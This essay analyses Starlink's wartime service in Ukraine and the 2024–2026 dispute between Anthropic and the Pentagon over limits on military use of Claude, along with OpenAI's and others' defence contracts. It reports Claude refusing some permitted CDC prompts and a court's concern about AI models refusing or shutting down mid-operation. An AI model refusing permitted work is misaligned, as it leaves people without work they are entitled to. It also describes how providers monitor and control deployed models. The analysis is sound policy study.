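The question of payment came up first. In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine, and the request became public in October. Musk said the bill for 2022 would be more than $100 million, according to Fortune (2023). He then changed his mind, writing, "The hell with it…we'll just keep funding Ukraine govt for free." It is unclear how much of the cost SpaceX had borne, because governments and donors had paid for many of the terminals. Ukraine's army already depended on the service when Musk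 started a public argument about its cost, which he ended within days.

This resembles hold-up, since SpaceX raised the question of payment after Ukraine had come to depend on its service. SpaceX could reasonably think it was the one being held up, because it had provided the service in an emergency and everyone then expected it to keep paying. Both views are plausible because nobody had agreed on a price or an end date.

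### Crimea, Kherson and drones

In September 2023, extracts from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk described a 2022 Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast, and that the Ukrainian drone submarines then lost their connection and washed ashore.

This account was wrong, and Isaacson corrected it within days. In his corrected version, quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, the Ukrainians thought coverage extended to Crimea, but it did not. They asked Musk to enable it for the attack, and he refused. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access* reports that The Washington Post, which had published an extract, added a correction saying Isaacson had "mischaracterized" what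 happened.

Musk's account agrees with the correction. He said he had refused an emergency request to enable Starlink as far as Sevastopol, the fleet's base in Crimea, according to Snopes (2023). He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Firstpost reported that he also said nobody at SpaceX had promised coverage over Crimea. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that the Russian fleet had then fired missiles at Ukrainian cities and killed civilians.

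The dispute is therefore about whether Musk should have refused, since both sides agree that he did. According to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*, Musk also justified his refusal by saying that Starlink's terms of service ruled out offensive military use. But Ukrainian artillery was already using Starlink to find targets, so a standard customer agreement was a poor guide to what SpaceX would accept.

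Reuters (2025) reported that in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk ordered staff to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine, including areas near Kherson. If the reporting is right, this would be more serious than his refusal near Crimea, because it meant withdrawing a service that troops were using. According to Semafor's (2025) summary of the investigation, drones lost connection and artillery units struggled to aim. Semafor also notes that SpaceX disputed the reporting. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so the order is less well established than the Crimea refusal.

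Five of those people said Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations. Reuters could not determine whether American officials discussed the outage with Musk afterwards. With a standing channel, the Ukrainians should at least have known whom to call. Such a channel might also have limited SpaceX's power to cut the service, much as a 2026 US rule bars vendors from disabling military AI systems.

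In February 2023, a year into the war, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because SpaceX had not intended the service for offensive use. Even if the limit was reasonable, Ukraine's army would have benefited from knowing about it before building its methods around the service.

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine. The contract gave SpaceX a paying government customer, but the Pentagon did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how far they settled the arguments about coverage and military use.

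A contract with the Pentagon also could not protect Ukraine from the US government. By early 2025 the US was reportedly using access to Starlink as leverage to get a share of Ukraine's critical minerals, according to Just Security. If so, Ukraine now faced a risk of hold-up from a government as well as from the company, and was in a weak position against either.

### What the airlines had settled

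The airlines and the military had written down answers to most of the questions that SpaceX, Ukraine and the Pentagon argued about.

| Question | Airlines | Starlink in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a duty to supply? | An activation order from a named official | Nothing; SpaceX chose to respond to a public request |
| Who pays, and how much? | The Pentagon, at a rate set beforehand | No settled payer or price |
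| Where does the service operate? | Where the military sends it, unless the airline refuses because of the risk | Where SpaceX enabled it, which Ukrainian planners did not always know |
| What is it for? | Carrying troops and cargo | No agreed line between communications and attack |

The airlines' preparation was harder than the table suggests. According to a U.S. Air Force history of the scheme, the idea "crept along for more than fifty years" and produced little except agreements and planning documents, but this slow coordination was necessary. Nobody had decades to prepare terms for Starlink in Ukraine, and SpaceX would have helped far less if it had waited for a contract. The stronger criticism is that terms still had not been agreed when disputes arose in September 2022, about seven months after the first terminals arrived. The airline contracts of the 1990s show that two sides can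 improve terms quickly once they know what went wrong.

The airlines' contracts also dealt with an easier problem, because aircraft have substitutes. In 2003 the military did not call up any of the 31 cargo aircraft in Stage I, and if one airline had refused a mission, another could usually have flown it. Ukraine had no comparable replacement for Starlink, so its bargaining position would have been weak even with a contract. The airlines were also dealing with their own government, while SpaceX was serving a foreign army as its own government watched.

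The other large difference is purpose. An airliner that takes soldiers to Saudi Arabia helps a war effort, but a satellite link that steers a drone into a warship is part of the attack itself. Agreeing on a price per mile would not have settled whether Musk should allow that use, though a contract could have settled who had the right to decide. Even without a contract, an accurate coverage map would have shown Ukraine's planners that their drones would lose contact near Crimea.

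## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024–2026

Anthropic put its limits on military use in writing, whereas Ukraine's planners had to guess which uses SpaceX would allow. US defence and intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Claude models under those limits from 2024. By the summer of 2025 the company had security clearances, a large Pentagon agreement and regular dealings with several agencies. But Anthropic and the Pentagon could not settle a disagreement over one contract clause, and in February 2026 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude.

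### What the channels covered

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes most of the channels in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which begins with a long account of undisputed facts. Anthropic itself announced the other three: its nuclear work, its advisory council, and its partnership with Palantir, a company that builds data systems for the military.

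| Date | Channel | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| From 2024 | Nuclear safeguards | The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge and helped Anthropic build a filter for it |
| November 2024 | Palantir partnership | Intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's platform, including for classified work |
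| March 2025 | Claude Gov | The Pentagon began using versions of Claude made for national security work |
| June 2025 | Cloud security approval | Agencies could use Claude with the most sensitive unclassified data |
| July 2025 | Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years to build AI into the Pentagon's work |
| August 2025 | Government-wide agreement | The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government |
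| August 2025 | Advisory council | Former senators and senior officials advised Anthropic on national security |

A Pentagon security agency also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. Most of these channels dealt with whether Anthropic could keep secrets and whether Claude worked. A usage policy set out what the military could do with Claude, and the companies that ran the platforms had to accept it. By January 2026 this policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

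Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring could not block anything. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or switch it off. Independently of any contract rule, Claude might still refuse some requests because of how Anthropic had trained it.

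The two sides had already dealt with one such problem. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency's staff were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and the companies that supplied the model to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The relationship therefore had terms that an official could read and apply. But Lin's account mentions no agreed procedure for changing them or for settling disagreements about what they meant.

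### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dates this demand to September in a later court petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The dispute therefore began before the January raid in Venezuela, which made it much worse.

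Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Between 4 December and 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei supported the exception for autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Testing could help to settle the disagreement over weapons. A better model might remove that disagreement, but it would make the one over surveillance more pressing because it could search through more information about people's lives.

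At a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to the two limits. Michael later said that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get permission, which he described as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy. The offer made the limits more flexible, but a commander who needed an exception would have had to wait for a company's answer, so the Pentagon's alarm is understandable.

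### The raid and the January memo

On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The military used Claude in the operation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article that cites Al Jazeera. Michael said that after an operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. Neither Michael nor Lin names the operation, but RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying it as the Maduro raid.

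Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. In *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) points out that Trump and his top general had described the raid in enough detail to make anyone at Anthropic wonder what part its technology had played.

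The Pentagon could reasonably worry that a supplier who questioned one operation might object to the next. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it could find out only by asking. With so many channels open, the executive should have been able to ask the Pentagon directly, as a matter of routine. Instead, the question apparently reached officials through another company, and they took it as a sign of disloyalty.

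On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a memo on AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This made the Pentagon's position in its talks with Anthropic a rule for every supplier and left Michael less room to compromise.

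The argument was also becoming public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei stayed polite in their emails, where both complained about the "noise".

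### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

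Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. They make more sense as bargaining, since both made it harder for Anthropic to refuse. But this reading suggests that Hegseth was not mainly worried about sabotage.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also told all military contractors, suppliers and partners to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no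 statute allowed him to order this. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February.

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February, the day after the government banned Anthropic, and according to Rinehart it depended heavily on the company's technology. The Washington Post reported on 4 March that Claude had been used in the war (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

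Michael did not finish his four-page justification until 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

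A private message that Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February also leaked on 4 March. In it, he accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their deal. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) apologised for the message's tone and promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the military needed to switch and the government allowed it. Claude thus remained available during the war, but under a temporary arrangement that both sides improvised after the relationship broke down.

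The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies also cut off access, although most of their work had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

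### Who should decide?

Hegseth made the government's case on 27 February, writing that the future of the armed forces was a matter for the president and the public, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose Amodei. A contract that forbids something the law allows gives the supplier some influence over military policy, even if the supplier never interferes in an operation. Someone also has to decide what counts as "mass surveillance" in a particular case, and a supplier that wrote the limit will expect a say.

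Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions. Amodei said its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Anthropic claimed a right to decline work it considered unsafe or wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. This argument works even if Anthropic is wrong about autonomous weapons. A builder who refuses a job because he thinks the design is unsafe may be mistaken, but the customer can hire someone else.

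The government's argument justifies buying from another company, but not forbidding contractors to use Claude in work unrelated to the military. It is stronger for contractors who build Claude into military systems, because Anthropic's limits could then affect the Pentagon indirectly. Lin considered this point, but noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his justification and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to cover risky subcontractors.

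Michael has also described the limits as broader than they were. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic barred the use of its software for weapons development and battlefield management, in comments reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, a conservative site with little reason to favour Anthropic, lists weapons development among the uses the company had allowed. If Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, understood the limits this way, the months of talks had worked less well than the polite emails suggest, though he may have been simplifying for television.

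### Rinehart's criticism

Rinehart agrees with the government that the state should determine lawful military use, and calls this "a fine and reasonable first step". But he objects to the Pentagon punishing a company for refusing the new terms. He also criticises the Pentagon's haste, because Hegseth's memo allowed 180 days to change the contracts and Hegseth designated Anthropic after 53.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Pentagon, because the 180 days were a deadline for officials to insert the clause, not a promise to negotiate for that long, and the two sides had been arguing about the same two exceptions since the autumn. But the memo did not require a decision by 27 February. Hegseth chose that deadline, which fell just before a war in which his forces would use Claude.

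Rinehart also criticizes the Pentagon for treating broader rights on paper as a substitute for understanding the technology. In his view, it cut back testing requirements and turned down joint research and evaluation with Anthropic. "In the name of control, it passed up the chance to learn," he writes. The Pentagon did still test each new Claude model before installing it.

His point applies best to autonomous weapons. Anthropic said that Claude was too unreliable for them, and Hegseth wanted the right to use it anyway. Joint trials could have shown how often Claude misidentified a target, and under what conditions, much as the Biggin Hill trials exposed the limits of Britain's air defences before the war. The Pentagon would have gained this knowledge even if it had bought from another developer. Trials would have done much less to settle the dispute over surveillance, which was about what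 the law ought to allow.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March because challenges under one of Hegseth's two statutes must go directly to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation challenged there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war.

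The two courts eventually reached opposite results, partly because the statutes differ.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
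| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government gave no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not followed the statute's procedure. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure was available and tell Congress which measures he had considered, but he only asserted that there were none. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

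In judging the government's motives, Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. Until the argument became public, officials had praised Claude and raised no concern about sabotage. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, and that doing so violated the company's right to free speech. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

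In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. They reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they held the statute applies based on what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

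The majority added that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes its statement that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The Pentagon had skipped steps that the statute required before a designation, but the majority considered this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

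Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The word "did" is almost certainly a misprint for "did not", since the argument as printed would support the majority.

### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The majority conflates limits set by contract with limits trained into the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about a usage policy, and a contract term cannot make a model shut down during an operation. A model's training can make it refuse, but the Pentagon would have faced that problem even if Anthropic had signed the "any lawful use" clause. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

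The government also changed its account of the danger. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once the Pentagon had installed it. The firm notes that the court found Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates sufficient grounds for the designation. But the Pentagon tests each new version before deciding whether to install it.

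A better argument for the majority's result is that tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet in a war, and the Pentagon may reasonably prefer a supplier whose values are closer to its own. A company's strong belief that some military uses are wrong may influence how it trains a model in ways that nobody notices until the model refuses. Officials don't need proof of sabotage to take this seriously. This risk is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for designating Anthropic without warning while the military was relying on Claude.

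Critics also think the majority's definition is too broad. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition they all manipulate their products. The defense secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but courts rarely question such findings.

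On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in its support. They had served under both parties, although the best known had worked for Democratic presidents. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their view that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court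 had not announced a decision on the request by late November.

Meanwhile, the government has continued to deal with Anthropic. In April the company gave agencies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos. In May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". The Pentagon had until 30 September to end its other work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

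### Why the channels produced no lasting terms

One possible explanation is that the channels never reached the disputed question, which was roughly true until September 2025. Officials vetted Anthropic's security, approved its cloud service and signed the $200 million agreement while both limits were in place, and Lin records no argument about the limits. Senior officials may have given the usage policy little thought because it was the platform companies that had to accept it.

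It does not explain what happened next, because Anthropic and the Pentagon spent the following five months discussing this question at the highest level, with draft clauses in front of them. Anthropic explained its reasons, and Hegseth told Amodei that he understood them. More meetings might have prevented the misunderstanding over the Venezuela raid, but they would not have made the Pentagon accept the limits or Anthropic give them up.

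The second explanation, that nothing bound either side, fits these months better. The Pentagon had worked under the two limits since 2024, but it had not promised to accept them in future contracts, and Anthropic had not promised to relax them. They had no neutral person to decide whether an operation crossed a line, and no agreed way to end the relationship. The exit terms should have been the easiest to write, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition and Hegseth wanted six months of continued service. Anthropic and the Pentagon also had nothing like the airlines' right to refuse a risky mission, which both sides of that arrangement could accept.

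As in the earlier hold-up example, the Pentagon tried to reopen the terms by threatening the rest of Anthropic's business. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A company that cared only about money would probably have agreed, but Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Lin's injunction then blocked the broadest orders, and in November, according to Adevărul, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. The Pentagon did not get its clause, though other developers may have drawn their own conclusions from the threat.

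The charge of exploiting dependence fits the Pentagon better than Anthropic, because Anthropic had already dropped most of its old limits and was only keeping the rest. Hegseth could reply that Anthropic had become important to classified work and then refused to adapt.

The third explanation is politics, and the evidence for it is strongest in the last week. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" before its deadline had expired, and he banned Claude from agencies that had no part in the dispute. Michael was still negotiating after he had called the company an unacceptable threat in his own memo. If he was right in his 4 March email that the two sides were "very close", the public orders may have prevented the private talks from producing an agreement. The email is limited evidence, however, because negotiators often say they are close in order to get a final concession.

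The D.C. Circuit's judges put less weight on politics. In their April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. The dates support their account of how the dispute began, since the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" months before the public quarrel and then made the clause a rule for everyone. But Anthropic's refusal of the clause does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

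Politics therefore explains the severity of the punishment better than it explains the lack of lasting terms. Without the public insults, the Pentagon might have ended the contract quietly and kept its other channels to Anthropic open. It might also have signed whatever Michael had drafted on 4 March. Even then, the terms would have lasted only as long as both sides wanted them to, unless they included a way to settle the next disagreement.

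## The military contracts other AI developers signed

While Anthropic was losing its military business over two limits on how its models could be used, other developers were agreeing to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. Google took the longest to agree. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to have software pick out people and vehicles in drone video. In the spring of 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A few days later it published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It kept the right to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

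Google dropped that promise in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google's earlier withdrawal from Project Maven had not stopped the project, because other contractors carried on the work, but it had shown that staff could make a company abandon a military contract. The 2025 reversal showed that a company can rewrite its own principles. A limit in a signed contract ought to last longer, because both parties must agree to change it.

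### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The company published the main clauses the next day in a statement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with its operational requirements and established safety procedures.

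OpenAI also has three red lines, which rule out using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes decisions automatically, as in a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract states them more narrowly. The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval. Intelligence work must comply with the Constitution and the surveillance laws, and may not include "unconstrained monitoring" of private information about US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents).

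OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud and not, for example, on a drone's own computer. OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems and can update them. These systems include classifiers, which are separate programs that check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether these researchers could stop a use they objected to or only report it.

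Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that the public reacted by uninstalling ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300 per cent higher than before, and that Claude was for a time the most popular app in the United States. On 2 March OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had added language on surveillance to their agreement. Under it, the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

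OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The comparison is closer than that.

| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI's terms, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
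| Company's view of use | Could not see prompts | Runs classifiers that check for forbidden uses |
| Company's control after delivery | Could not alter or switch off an installed model | Runs and updates its own safety systems |

OpenAI's written limit on weapons is weaker because it depends on what the Pentagon's rules require, but the company's technical means of enforcing it are stronger if they work as OpenAI describes.

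These safeguards have gaps. Running models only in the cloud does not rule out every fully autonomous weapon. OpenAI argues that such weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its signal, but Ukraine's use of Starlink showed that a weapon can take instructions over a satellite link. Classifiers check what passes through the model but may not reveal what it is for. A request to match names with phone numbers can look much the same whether the people live in Tehran or Ohio.

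### Do the limits bind the Pentagon?

Critics doubt that a contract permitting all lawful uses restrains the government much. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat and former law professor, wrote to Hegseth in July that such a standard leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. She pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Under such a contract, any real limit on these weapons therefore has to come from Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

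OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the two sides signed it, so the Pentagon must still meet the old standard if the rules become looser. That reading would make the limits much firmer, but the published clauses only partly support it. The sentence requiring rigorous testing of autonomous systems cites the Pentagon's weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, while the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. OpenAI could argue that the two sentences should be read together, but the Pentagon could respond that the drafters would have dated both references if they had meant to fix both.

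Even if OpenAI is right, the 2023 rules leave much open to interpretation. Directive 3000.09, as quoted by Warren, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees another gap because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The directive also has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so the contract's requirement for "rigorous" testing is harder to apply.

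The amended terms on surveillance are more substantial. Warren notes that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include personal data about Americans. By accepting a ban on deliberate tracking with such data, the Pentagon seems to have given up something it could have argued was lawful. The remaining weakness is that the ban depends on intent. If an analyst searches purchased location data for foreign agents and the model also turns up the movements of thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could say that it did not track them deliberately. Warren asked whether the contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

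OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but it would first have to learn of the breach. Some of the terms also depend on the Pentagon's oversight. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that oversight. It describes a GAO survey, published in October, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey was small and some projects were at an early stage, so it cannot show how the Pentagon treats OpenAI's models, but a clause that relies on established safety procedures is less effective if few people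 are available to carry them out.

### What OpenAI accepted and Anthropic refused

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic could have taken. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he said the contracts cite existing legal authorities and include some agreed safety mechanisms. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic, and it opposed the designation.

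The wording may partly explain the different outcomes. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI tied its prohibitions mostly to existing law and policy, so the Pentagon could accept them without conceding that a supplier may forbid a lawful military use. The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having a veto, so this may have mattered more to it than the practical difference between the limits.

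The 2 March amendment complicates this explanation, because its ban on tracking with purchased data covers part of what Anthropic had wanted. Michael's new draft for Anthropic followed two days later, so he may have been willing to offer something similar.

### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run other companies' AI on its classified networks. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the first press release named seven companies, and the Pentagon added Oracle later that day. The seven were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The list included Google, eight years after Project Maven, but not Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) noted that OpenAI and SpaceX already had agreements for military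 use, and that reports of Google's had appeared earlier that week.

The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and names the two classified environments, Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier it cannot easily replace. It did not publish the contracts, their value, their length or any limits on use. As evidence of success, it said that 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil in five months. This shows that the tools are popular, but not how well they perform in classified operations.

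The eight companies also cannot all substitute for one another, which limits the Pentagon's choice. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here largely for their data centres, and Nvidia for its chips. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not yet publicly released a model, according to Warren. If OpenAI withdrew its models in a crisis, the Pentagon could run a replacement in Oracle's data centres but would have to get the model from another company. Google and SpaceX could provide one if their models were already installed and staff knew how to use them.

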